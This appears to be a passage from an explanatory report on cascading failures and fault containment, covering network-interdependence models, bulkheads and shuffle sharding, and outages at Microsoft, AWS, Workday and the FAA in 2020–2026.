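The model assumes that λ stays the same throughout a cascade, which is often wrong. Among the ten servers that share work evenly, the first failure causes no others, but a second, unrelated failure overloads the remaining eight. An estimate of λ from the first failure would have been zero. The model also leaves out common causes, how the parts are connected and what the operators do. It explains why a system with little spare capacity is fragile, but it can't predict how far a particular failure will spread.

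### Networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) examines the layout of connections using a model of two networks with the same number of nodes, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. A node works only if its partner in the other network works and it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

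The cascade begins when some nodes in the first network fail. Their partners in the second network fail too, which may cut off other nodes in that network from its largest connected group. The nodes that are cut off also fail, along with their partners in the first network, which may cut off more nodes there. This repeats until no more nodes fail.

When the links in each network are random, a short equation gives the result. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node before the damage, and P the share of nodes still working at the end. The chance that none of a node's links leads to the working group is e^(−kP). For a single network,

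P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

With two interdependent networks, a node needs a connection to the working group in both, so the term in brackets appears twice:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

With four links per node, a single network's large connected group shrinks gradually as nodes fail and disappears when about 75% have failed. Two interdependent networks collapse after the loss of about 39%. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes still work, and a little more damage stops them all. A single network with the same initial damage would still have about 54% of its nodes working.

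The result depends on how completely the networks rely on each other. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) found that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough nodes need a partner. Real power grids differ from the model in other ways. A substation doesn't necessarily shut down when it loses its communication link, and a section cut off from the rest of the grid can keep running if it has its own generators. The model also doesn't include the flow of electricity, so it can't show how overloads disconnect lines far from the original fault.

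*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali and colleagues, 2017) tested how much this matters by comparing the simple model with more detailed models of a power grid and its communication system. In all but the most extreme case, closer links between the two systems made the grid less vulnerable, because communication let the control system respond during a cascade. The Italian blackout of 2003, the main real example in the 2010 paper, also fits the simple model poorly. Europe's grid operators traced it to a line in Switzerland that discharged to a tree, and to the overloading of other lines afterwards.

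The abrupt collapse follows from the model's assumptions, and it is a good reason not to assume that doubling the damage will double the effect. But we can infer little about any actual grid from the 39% threshold.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, a cascading failure spread through Microsoft 365's network gateways, the servers that route users' traffic to services such as Outlook and Teams. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final review published eight days later, attributed the failure to a latent defect combined with three conditions that were each within the normal range.

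The defect came from a fix that Microsoft had written specially for these servers and began to roll out in July. Charles Lamanna, the executive vice-president responsible, said that the change had run worldwide for more than three months without problems, as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Under certain loads, the fix caused *lock contention*, in which many tasks queue for a resource that only one can use at a time. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had mostly load-tested older machines with fewer cores.

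At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams requests time out, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Teams automatically moved its traffic to a redundant gateway that also served Exchange Online, the email service. The failover worked, but it increased the load on that gateway and changed its traffic pattern.

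Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. Lamanna at first attributed this to an unrelated issue the day before, but the final review describes it as planned maintenance. Microsoft said the missing capacity would not have caused an outage by itself. If the other servers shared the work evenly, each carried 16% more than its normal load, not counting the traffic from Teams.

The main incident began at 16:20 UTC, about 15 hours after the failover, at the daily peak of North American traffic. The defect exhausted the memory and processors of some servers, which stopped responding. Microsoft's traffic management then sent their users to other servers, as it does in any ordinary failure. People Matters' *Over 80 pc of servers were down at peak of global outage* quotes Lamanna's explanation that this rerouting "increased the likelihood for the same problem to occur on the remaining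 endpoints". The effects spread across the fleet in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. The final review gives that figure for North America.

With 80% of servers missing, each remaining server would carry five times its normal load if the traffic were shared evenly. The real figure probably differed, because traffic also moved to other regions and users' software kept trying to connect. But ordinary spare capacity would not cover anything close to a fivefold load.

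The outage combined a common cause with a cascade. The gateway servers with the July change all shared a weakness, as the two computers on Ariane 5 did. The redirected traffic then created the conditions that triggered the weakness. Microsoft believed it had enough spare capacity, but the defect had effectively lowered the load the servers could handle.

The outage also spread through dependencies between services. Some calendar and presence functions in Teams stopped working because they needed data from Exchange Online. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic reported errors in the connectors that link their AI products to Microsoft 365. Microsoft's own AI assistant, Copilot, was also affected, but the company ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes.

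Most of this account comes from Microsoft, and outsiders can check some of the traffic but can't inspect the defect. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* uses data from the network-monitoring company Kentik and also concludes that automatic failover overloaded working servers. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, reports that response times on the wider internet did not change, which supports Microsoft's claim that the fault lay inside its own platform.

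### Why recovery took almost a day

According to El Cronista (2026), Microsoft established only at 19:20 UTC, three hours into the incident, that it was short of servers rather than facing a surge in traffic. The two are easy to confuse because both raise the load on each server still running.

Servers that returned to service received so much waiting traffic that they stopped responding again. Restoring a few at a time would fail because those few would have to carry all the traffic. If each server can handle at most 1.25 times its normal load, at least 80% of the servers must be running before they can take the full traffic. Until then, operators have to limit the traffic that reaches them.

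Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change could not quickly undo one that was several months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code. They took each server out of service, restarted it, applied the update, restarted it again and returned it to use. iTnews reports that they did this in large blocks, sometimes more than half a region at a time. By 07:20 UTC on 13 November, an update had reversed the change on part of the capacity, and Microsoft recorded the end of the impact at 16:10.

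The repeated overloading resembles a metastable failure, and the Kentik data also show that repeated connection attempts made recovery harder. But it wasn't purely metastable, because Microsoft's servers still contained the defect, whereas nothing in the retry example is broken once the network recovers. Cutting the traffic for a while might have let the servers restart, but the next busy period could have brought them down again.

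Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier because they could move to Microsoft's other gateway system, which Lamanna described as independent and different in design. Exchange Online could not move, so its gateway as a whole was a single point of failure for email, even though it consisted of thousands of separate units.

### Why the failure crossed regions

Microsoft had divided the gateway into units and regions so that a failure in one would not reach the others. In its preliminary account, the company said these boundaries had failed because of a "separate issue", which it did not describe. Information Age's *Microsoft issues 'Code Red' after huge global outage* reports that the final review concluded that Microsoft's "regional failure zones are too large" and that its traffic design could carry failures to other regions.

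The failure spread partly through a rule meant to protect users from the loss of one region. When North America ran out of working servers, traffic management sent North American users to other regions, which became overloaded too.

However, press accounts of the final review don't identify the "separate issue" or explain why the divisions between units within a region did so little. A mechanism that should have stopped the traffic may have malfunctioned, or Microsoft may never have designed one for a failure this large. Regular tests might have revealed a malfunction, but if the design allowed the traffic through, the regions would have remained exposed even if the mechanism had passed its tests.

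### The promised repairs

Microsoft has promised to change how it distributes traffic and how Teams responds to failures, shrink its failure zones and partition the gateway's capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that the work will continue into 2027 and that some steps have no date yet.

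Internal memos that Reuters reviewed describe a wider programme called Code Red. It includes load shedding, faster recovery and a target of resolving future incidents worldwide within an hour. Microsoft also plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse data on the health of its systems.

Changing the Teams failover removes one trigger, but another could produce the same overload. Load shedding and partitions would help regardless of the trigger. If 80% of a group's servers are missing, the rest can stay at their normal load by rejecting 80% of requests. Most users would still have no email, but the remaining servers would keep running and handle the other fifth of requests.

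Jason Henderson, the president of the division, wants urgent security fixes to reach every region safely within an hour of detecting a problem. An earlier urgent fix took five to six days. Faster releases shorten how long customers are exposed to a known weakness, but they leave less time to notice a harmful change before it reaches every region. A slow release was not enough to catch the problem with the July fix, which spread over several weeks and caused no visible trouble until November.

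## How should a system be divided so that a failure stays where it starts?

Microsoft had divided its email gateway into units and regions, but the failure of November 2026 spread across them. Engineers divide systems for many reasons, such as letting several teams work at once, and a division that serves one purpose may not serve another. A boundary can contain a failure only if it blocks the route by which that failure would spread.

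### Why modules don't necessarily contain failures

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems usually consist of parts that interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with each other. He called such systems *nearly decomposable*. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon even out, almost regardless of what happens in other rooms. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

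Simon also told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts and who must put down their work whenever a customer telephones. When Tempus does this, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts and joins those into larger groups, so he loses only the group he is working on. Simon calculated that with a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Reading notes from MIT credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with finding an error in this calculation. The correct ratio is about 2,000.

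Hora's finished groups are safe because dropping one doesn't affect the others. Parts of a computer system can affect each other in more ways, and a failure can cross a weak link quickly, whereas heat crosses it slowly. A single message may be enough to spread the failure, as when Ariane 5's main computer mistook diagnostic data for flight data.

David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) gives the classic advice on where to divide a program. It compares two versions of a small indexing program. In the first, each module performs one step of the work, such as reading the lines or sorting them. In the second, each module hides one design decision that might later change, such as how the program stores its lines. Changing the storage method would mean rewriting every module in the first version but only one in the second.

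Parnas's criterion makes a program easier to write and maintain by limiting how far a change to the code spreads, but it doesn't limit what a faulty module can do while the program is running. If all the modules use the same memory and processor, one of them can overwrite another's data or get stuck in a loop and stop the rest from running. To prevent this, the computer has to enforce boundaries between the modules.

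### Partitioning time and memory in aircraft computers

Aircraft makers traditionally gave each function, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle, its own computers. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, explains that this contained faults well because the functions shared very little. But it was expensive, and a large airliner could carry as many as 50 processors for its major functions. Manufacturers therefore began to run several functions on one shared computer, which requires *partitioning* to stop a fault in one function from affecting the others. Rushby's test is that software in one partition must behave and perform the same way whatever the software in the other partitions does, apart from intended communication.

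Partitioning memory stops one function from overwriting another's program or data. A hardware unit checks every memory address that the software uses, and only a small, trusted program called the kernel can change the unit's settings. Partitioning time stops a function from monopolizing the processor. The kernel might give a function 20 milliseconds in every 100, and when that time is up, a timer returns control to the kernel even if the function is stuck. With a fixed timetable, however, a busy function can't count on getting time that another leaves unused.

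Shared devices need protection too. If a function runs out of time while using a disk, the kernel can take the disk away, but the data on it may be half-written. Rushby recommends giving each shared device to a separate partition that checks requests from the other partitions. He cites the loss of the Clementine spacecraft, where a software fault sent garbage over an unprotected data link and a device processed it as a command to fire all the thrusters.

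Without partitioning, a minor program could bring down a critical one, so engineers would have to verify both to the critical program's standard. Partitioning lets them concentrate on the critical software and the partitions themselves, but they still have to show that the partitions work. Complying with ARINC 653, a common standard for partitioned systems, doesn't ensure robust partitioning, according to a passage from the standard quoted by Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools.

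Partitioning also can't stop wrong data that arrives through a permitted channel. MCAS was supposed to receive readings from the angle-of-attack sensor, so a partition around MCAS would have let the false readings through.

Separating functions can create a hazard. Engine thrust and the aircraft's pitch affect each other, but the autothrottle controlled thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, with nothing to coordinate them. Rushby quotes an account of the two systems repeatedly disrupting each other, especially in turbulence. Designers added special modes to cope, and Rushby connects the resulting complexity with the confusion about automation that contributed to several fatal crashes. He thinks functions that depend closely on each other need to be designed together, and that shared computers would make this easier.

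### Separate pools of servers

Cloud companies use a similar idea, which they call a *bulkhead* after the walls that divide a ship's hull. If the online shop from the earlier example reserves 50 of its 200 places for payments, a slow payment service can fill only those 50, and the other 150 stay free for people browsing. The drawback is that on a busy day, customers wait to pay while some of the 150 places are empty.

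*REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022), a guide from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends dividing a service into *cells*, separate groups of servers that each serve some of the customers. If one cell fails, customers in the others should notice nothing. But something has to direct each customer to the right cell, and if that requires a complicated lookup service, the risk moves to that service. Cells also lose some of their independence if they call one another.

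Small pools need more spare capacity than large ones. Eight servers that share all their work can each run at 87.5% of capacity and still cover the loss of one. If the same eight work in four separate pairs, each can run at only 50%, because its partner may have to take over all of its work.

*Shuffle sharding* gives better protection with the same eight servers. AWS developed it for Route 53, its service for looking up internet addresses, and explains it in *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*. Suppose one customer sends requests that crash any server that handles them. With four fixed pairs, that customer takes down one pair and the quarter of customers assigned to it. With shuffle sharding, each customer gets two servers chosen from all eight. There are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs, so if customers are spread evenly among them, only 1 in 28 shares the harmful customer's pair.

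Many of the others still lose one server:

| Effect on customers | Four fixed pairs | Any 2 of 8 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Lose both servers | 7 in 28 | 1 in 28 |
| Lose one server | none | 12 in 28 |
| Lose neither | 21 in 28 | 15 in 28 |

In both arrangements, two of the eight servers are down. Shuffle sharding spreads the loss so that most of the affected customers still have one working server. This helps them only if their software tries the other server when one doesn't answer, and if that server has spare capacity. If each customer normally divides its work equally between its two servers, the load on each of the six survivors rises by 29%, so the servers would normally have to run below about 78% of capacity to absorb the increase. With fixed pairs, the load on the other six would not rise.

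The advantage grows with the number of servers. Route 53 gives each customer's domain four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations, and no two domains share more than two servers. If someone floods one domain with traffic, every other domain still has at least two unaffected servers.

Shuffle sharding protects other customers only if the harmful customer stays on its assigned servers. A traffic manager that moved that customer to a new pair after each crash would soon bring down all eight servers. Shuffle sharding also does not protect against a faulty update that reaches every server.

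### Circuit breakers and load shedding

A *circuit breaker* in software stops calls to a service that keeps failing. For example, after five calls in a row have timed out, the shop's software stops contacting the payment service and immediately shows customers a message that payment is unavailable. Half a minute later it lets one test call through, and if that succeeds, normal service resumes. This keeps the shop's capacity free for other requests and gives the payment service time to recover. A circuit breaker can also stop an AI agent from repeatedly calling a broken tool.

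A circuit breaker can cut off a service that mostly works. Suppose the payment service has five cells and one fails. If the shop's breaker trips when 20% of calls fail, it refuses the four-fifths of customers whose payments would have gone through. A separate breaker for each cell would avoid this, but the shop would then have to know how the payment service is divided.

Load shedding has a limit too, because rejecting a request takes some effort. Let a server's capacity be 1,000 requests per second, and suppose that rejecting a request takes a tenth of the work of answering one. If D requests arrive per second and the server answers A of them, then at full capacity

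A + 0.1(D − A) = 1,000

At 5,000 requests per second, the server can answer about 556 of them. At 10,000, it spends all its time rejecting requests and answers none, so something in front of it has to block part of the traffic. Someone also has to decide in advance which requests matter most, or the server may reject a payment and load a picture instead.

### Staged rollout and the Azure outage of 2020

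A faulty update can reach every pool at once, so companies release changes in stages. In a *staged rollout*, an update goes first to a test system, then to a few users, and to everyone only if no problems appear. Microsoft describes this process for its sign-in service, Azure Active Directory. It runs automated health checks before each step, and a full rollout takes more than a week.

Each stage of a rollout has to be large enough and last long enough to reveal a defect. If an update gives each server a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing per day, a one-day trial on ten servers has a 1% chance of producing a crash. On 1,000 servers, the chance is 63%. Defects that appear only under unusual conditions can pass every stage, as the one that caused the Microsoft 365 outage did.

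On 28 September 2020, Microsoft's staged-rollout system failed. Microsoft had prepared an update to Azure Active Directory for a test stage that held no customer data. Changes normally passed through five stages over several days, according to a Microsoft statement quoted in Privacy Ninja's *Microsoft Explains The Cause Of The Recent Office 365 Outage*. A latent defect prevented the release system from targeting the test stage correctly, so the update went to all the stages at once. The update made the service's software crash on start-up, according to Microsoft's analysis in Tech Monitor (2020).

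Microsoft tried to undo the update, but a separate defect in the rollback mechanism caused further delay (CRN, *Six Things To Know About the Latest Microsoft Cloud Outage*). The main disruption lasted about three hours, and the last users recovered two hours later (MSPoweruser, *Microsoft posts root cause analysis*, 2020). In Australia, only 37% of sign-in attempts succeeded (ChannelNews, *Microsoft Blames Outages On Bug*). People who had already signed in could keep working.

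Azure Active Directory ran in many data centres, with isolation boundaries between its partitions. Those boundaries could contain the failure of a data centre, but the release system had access to every partition, so a defect in it could affect them all. A check in each partition could have reduced that risk by rejecting any update without a record of passing the previous stage, provided that the check didn't rely on the same release software.

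The repair was still unfinished when another sign-in outage followed on 15 March 2021. Microsoft had completed only one of two phases of a new rollout process and planned to finish the other around the middle of the year, Redmond Channel Partner (2021) reported. Microsoft expected the finished process to prevent both kinds of outage. It had also begun to introduce a backup sign-in system, but this didn't help in March. According to Microsoft's *Notification* about the outage, the backup could issue tokens, the digital passes that show a user has signed in, but checking whether a token was valid still depended on the part that had failed.

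### Last good settings and the AWS outage of 2025

Many services depend on a management system that starts new servers, updates addresses and changes settings. If that system stops, the service can often keep running on its last good settings. Users who had signed in before the Azure failure benefited from this because they didn't need to sign in again straight away. However, the settings grow out of date. The service can't add capacity, and it may still admit somebody whose access an administrator has tried to cancel.

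AWS's outage of October 2025 tested both this technique and the boundaries between AWS's regions. It began in Northern Virginia at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October and lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to software that updated the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Three copies of this software ran independently in separate zones. Each could apply the latest plan, a list of the addresses to use:

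1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then took unusually long to apply it.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up then deleted the old plan while it was in use, which left DynamoDB's regional address empty.

The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the copies could repair, so engineers had to intervene. Running the three copies in separate zones protected them against the loss of a zone, but they still interfered with one another because all three could change the same address record.

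The regional boundary held for much of the basic work. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Northern Virginia fell behind. Even inside the region, existing servers kept running because they didn't need the management system, but customers couldn't start new ones.

Some services in other regions failed because they relied on Northern Virginia for one small task. Redshift, a data-analysis service, used an identity service there to look up which groups a user belonged to. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who signed in with identities from that service could not run queries, while those with accounts local to Redshift could. Some customers also got errors signing in to the AWS control website in other regions.

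The support centre moved to another region as planned, but customers still couldn't open or update cases. Its designers had built it to bypass a supporting system that gave no usable answer. But the system returned invalid answers that the bypass did not catch, and these blocked legitimate customers.

Engineers restored DynamoDB's address by 2:25 am, but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours. AWS's management system has to renew a lease, a temporary claim, on each physical server before it can start anything new there. So many leases had expired that the system's attempts to renew them timed out, which created more work. Engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system, and all the leases were back by 5:28 am, but the limits continued to block some requests for new servers for hours.

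Then a backlog of network settings built up. New servers went into service before their settings arrived, so they failed health checks even when nothing was wrong with them. Automatic failover therefore removed working capacity until engineers switched it off at 9:36 am. AWS later promised to limit how much capacity this mechanism could remove, because a safeguard meant to isolate faulty parts can itself cause an outage if it removes too many healthy ones.

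Some Redshift databases stayed down until early on 21 October. Their credentials had expired, and the automation tried to replace the servers but couldn't while new ones were unavailable. A service can run on its last good settings only until something it needs expires, so designers have to make credentials and leases last longer than a plausible outage. However, this also gives anyone who steals the credentials more time to use them.

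InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage started a debate about whether companies should run their systems in several regions. Doing so would have helped many of them, but it is expensive. If either of two regions must be able to carry all the traffic, the company has to pay for twice the capacity it normally uses or be able to add more in an emergency. The second region also helps only if it doesn't depend on the first. A company using Redshift in two regions with the affected kind of identity would have lost access to it in both.

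### How much connection is best?

Isolating part of a system can stop a failure from spreading, but it also cuts that part off from its neighbours' help. In an electricity grid, areas with too little power can import it from others, but the same lines can carry a disturbance from one area to the next. Operators or automatic equipment therefore sometimes open the lines and split the grid into *islands*, which run separately until it is safe to reconnect them.

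Supply and demand must match in each island at every moment. An island that uses 1,000 megawatts and generates only 900 has to disconnect about a tenth of its demand within seconds, or the imbalance may shut down its generators. An island with a surplus needs to reduce its output. Italy became an island during the blackout of 2003, when it lost its connections to neighbouring countries. It had been importing a lot of power, and its grid collapsed even though automatic equipment disconnected some customers.

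Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, used a simple model to look for the best amount of connection between networks. Each node can hold a certain load. When a node has too much, it passes its load to its neighbours, which may then become overloaded too. The researchers simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the share of nodes linked to the other network.

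As the share of linked nodes rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would hit more than half of one network fell by about 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the load. With more links, the chance rose again, because load could return more easily from the other network and every extra link raised the amount of load in the system.

The number of links between the networks that was best for one of them was not best for the pair, because the largest cascades across both grew as links were added. The best number could also differ between the networks. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, the smaller-capacity network did best with about 5% of its nodes linked to the other, and the larger-capacity one with about 30%.

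These percentages can't be applied to a real grid, because the model leaves out the laws of electricity and assumes that every new link brings more load. When Brummitt and colleagues kept the total number of links constant by replacing internal links with links to the other network, the largest cascades across the pair didn't grow significantly. This suggests that the added load was the main reason they grew in the original model. An operator who builds a new line and keeps its capacity in reserve might therefore get the benefit with less of the risk.

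The result seems to conflict with the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, in which links between networks only made collapse more likely. Each link in that model is a dependency, whereas in the model by Brummitt and colleagues a neighbour can take some of the load. Real connections often do both. For example, a second cloud region can take over traffic from the first, but it may also need the first region's identity service.

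Designers can let parts of a system help each other with less risk by removing dependencies of that kind and limiting how much work one part accepts from another. A region that normally runs at 70% of capacity could accept redirected traffic until it reached 90% and reject the rest, so that the extra load didn't make it fail too.

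## Why do hidden functions and interactions go unnoticed?

A region can limit the work it accepts from another only if its designers know that such work may arrive. In many of the accidents described so far, the designers didn't know about the connection that mattered, or the operators didn't know that a safeguard had stopped working. Such problems go unnoticed for four main reasons: safeguards sit idle until something goes wrong, tests leave out some real conditions, each team knows mainly its own part, and a large system has more combinations of settings than anyone could test.

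### Safeguards that sit idle

A simple formula estimates how much of the time a safeguard is broken without anyone knowing. Suppose it fails λ times a year on average and engineers test it every τ years. A failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests, so if failures are rare, the safeguard is out of action for a fraction of the time of about

λτ / 2

A standby pump that fails once in 50 years on average is broken about 5% of the time if engineers test it every five years, and 1% of the time if they test it every year. This assumes the tests reveal every fault.

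A broken safeguard can also act when it should do nothing. In the 1990s, the power engineers Arun Phadke and James Thorp studied this problem in the *relays* that protect electricity grids (see, for example, *Expose Hidden Failures to Prevent Cascading Outages*, 1996). Relays measure the current and voltage on a power line and disconnect it when they detect a fault.

Suppose one line runs from substation A to substation B, and another continues from B to C. A short circuit occurs on the second line, just beyond B. In one common design, the relays respond like this:

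1. The relay at A measures a surge of current towards B, but it can't distinguish a fault just before B from one just after it.
2. A relay at B detects that the fault is on the far side and sends a blocking signal to A.
3. The relay at A leaves the first line connected, while other relays disconnect the second.

If the transmitter at B is broken, no blocking signal arrives, and the relay at A disconnects a healthy line. The grid then loses two lines almost at once, but the N-1 rule guarantees only that it can survive losing one.

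The broken transmitter makes no difference when there is no short circuit, or when the short circuit is on the first line, because the relays should not send a blocking signal in either case. The equipment could therefore handle several faults correctly without anyone having a reason to inspect it.

Phadke and Thorp defined a hidden failure's *region of vulnerability* as the area in which a disturbance would set it off. These regions overlap, so one short circuit can test many relays at once. If it tests 20, and each has a 1% chance of a hidden failure, there is an 18% chance that at least one disconnects a healthy line.

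### The Workday outage

Regular tests can find hidden failures, but they can also cause outages. On 13 November 2026 Workday, whose software handles payroll and working hours for more than 11,500 organisations, was testing its backup systems. Its disaster-recovery services unexpectedly connected to the live databases and left some of the data inconsistent, according to notices to customers quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Workday Down*. Workday took parts of its service offline, and employees of affected customers could not clock in or check their pay.

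The company said the problem affected two data centres and that service was back by about 11 am Eastern time the next day, according to Hollywood Life's *Workday Outage*. The company did not say how many customers were affected and has not publicly explained how the connection came about.

A recovery system must be able to do whatever the live system does, so it often has the same software and similar access rights. This makes a mistaken connection between them more dangerous, because the live databases may accept the recovery system's commands as valid. The link between the two was a hidden interaction that ordinary operation would not have revealed while the recovery services were idle.

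### Tests that leave out real conditions

Engineers usually base their tests on the same assumptions they used to design the system. They tested Ariane 5's inertial units and Microsoft's July change, but not under the conditions in which each later failed.

Long periods of operation are especially hard to reproduce in tests. In 2015 the FAA issued an airworthiness directive for the Boeing 787 because a software counter in the units that control its generators would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. If all the units had been started at the same time, they would shut down at the same time, and the aircraft could lose all its AC electrical power. The counter was probably a signed 32-bit integer that increased by one every hundredth of a second, because such a counter reaches its maximum value of 2,147,483,647 after 248.6 days.

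A week of tests could not have exposed this defect, however many aircraft Boeing used, unless the engineers had set the counter forward. Boeing found it in the laboratory before any 787 lost power this way in flight. Airlines had to switch the units off and on again at regular intervals until Boeing could change the software.

### Features that conflict

Telephone companies ran into another form of the problem when they began adding services such as call waiting and call forwarding. Two features could each work as specified but conflict when customers used them together. Engineers called this the *feature-interaction problem*.

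Suppose Alice's parents block calls from their home telephone to Carol's number. Alice calls Bob from home, but Bob has forwarded his calls to Carol, so the network connects Alice to Carol. The blocking feature checked the number Alice dialled, which was Bob's and was allowed. The forwarding feature sent Bob's calls where he wanted them to go. A test of either feature alone would have found nothing wrong.

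The blocking feature could check the final destination instead, but Alice's exchange may not have that information. Bob may use a different telephone company, and he may not want callers to learn where he forwards his calls. Someone also has to decide whether the parents' instruction should override Bob's, because neither specification covers this.

Each new feature makes conflicts between features harder to find. A system with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, so 20 features make 190 pairs and 100 make 4,950. The team that adds the hundredth feature would have to check it against 99 others, most of which other people wrote.

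### Accidents without a broken part

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson distinguishes safety from reliability, which means that a component meets its specification. She argues that accidents can happen even when every component is reliable, because a specification may be wrong for the system around the component.

One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Its software was supposed to stop the engines when sensors in the legs detected the landing. But unfolding the legs high above the surface could briefly produce the same signal. Investigators concluded that the software had probably stored this false signal and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. They could not confirm this, because the spacecraft sent no data during its descent. The engineers knew that unfolding the legs could produce a false signal, but the software requirements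 did not mention it.

It is reasonable to call the missing requirement a fault, but doing so doesn't help an engineer who is looking for broken parts. A more reliable sensor would have sent the same signal, and a second computer with the same software would also have stopped the engines. A fault tree could include the false signal, but only if its author already knew that unfolding the legs might affect the software. This is why Leveson favours methods of hazard analysis that examine how parts control one another.

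### More combinations than anyone can test

Even a single team that understood every part of a system could not test every way the parts might interact. A program with 34 on/off settings has 2³⁴ possible combinations, or about 17 billion. Trying them all at one test per second would take 544 years. At a thousand tests per second, it would take about 199 days, but ten more settings would bring the time back to more than 500 years.

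Many defects depend on only a few settings, which makes them easier to find. A defect that appears whenever three particular settings are on will show up in one random combination in eight, while one that needs ten will show up in only about one in 1,000. Testers can therefore reduce the work by using covering arrays, which are lists of tests chosen to include every small combination of settings.

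Systems also respond to the order and timing of events, which are harder to test than on/off settings. Ten events can happen in more than 3.6 million orders. The DynamoDB outage of 2025 required one copy of a program to be slow at the moment another was deleting old plans, so a test with the same software and settings would usually have passed.

### The US ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the day of the Workday outage, the FAA stopped departures across the United States. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that it was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The trouble began during routine work at a remote radio communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing an old copper connection with fibre and installing a new router. The FAA had also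 blamed L3Harris for the Dallas outage of 2025.

WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports the preliminary account that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When he tried again on 13 November, he didn't realize that the primary fibre line had a fault, which prevented the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said that the technician "ultimately forced it through" and that this set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line.

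MeriTalk reports that the technical problem began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time. The network received only about 200 to 250 connection attempts per second, but they destabilised older equipment that carried radio and radar data. The problem affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude, and at times controllers had trouble with both their primary and backup lines.

L3Harris had replaced equipment at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier, and when the El Dorado router came on, the Amarillo equipment began flooding the network too, according to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy in IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*.

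The FAA issued the ground stop at 3:54 pm and lifted it at 8:15 pm. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began. They all landed safely because some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking traffic from the two sites. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on the routers there and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar routers. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

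The companies and officials involved have given different explanations:

| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the routers' manufacturer, Juniper | The devices "did not fail" and worked as the installer had configured them |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse |
| Bedford | A bad installation exposed a design flaw |
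| Duffy | L3Harris configured and placed a sound router wrongly, so messages kept circulating |

These explanations could all be at least partly true. A device can follow its settings exactly when those settings are wrong for its place in the network, and an older router can react badly to the result. If HPE's statement is true, its equipment did not malfunction, but it may still have helped cause the flood. Each party also has an interest in who is blamed.

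At a Senate hearing on 2 December, Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had disrupted the whole network when 68 earlier ones had caused no trouble (AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*). Those 68 installations were only limited evidence of safety, because even if one installation in 100 caused a flood, there would be about a 50% chance that 68 in a row would not. Bedford said that nobody had noticed the flaw until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time", according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. If the faulty fibre line was one of those elements, installations on healthy lines could not have revealed the problem.

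The ground stop is therefore only a partial example of Leveson's point, because one part was probably broken. But a fault in the fibre line to one remote site would normally affect little beyond that site. It became a national problem only because of an interaction that L3Harris had not found in years of testing.

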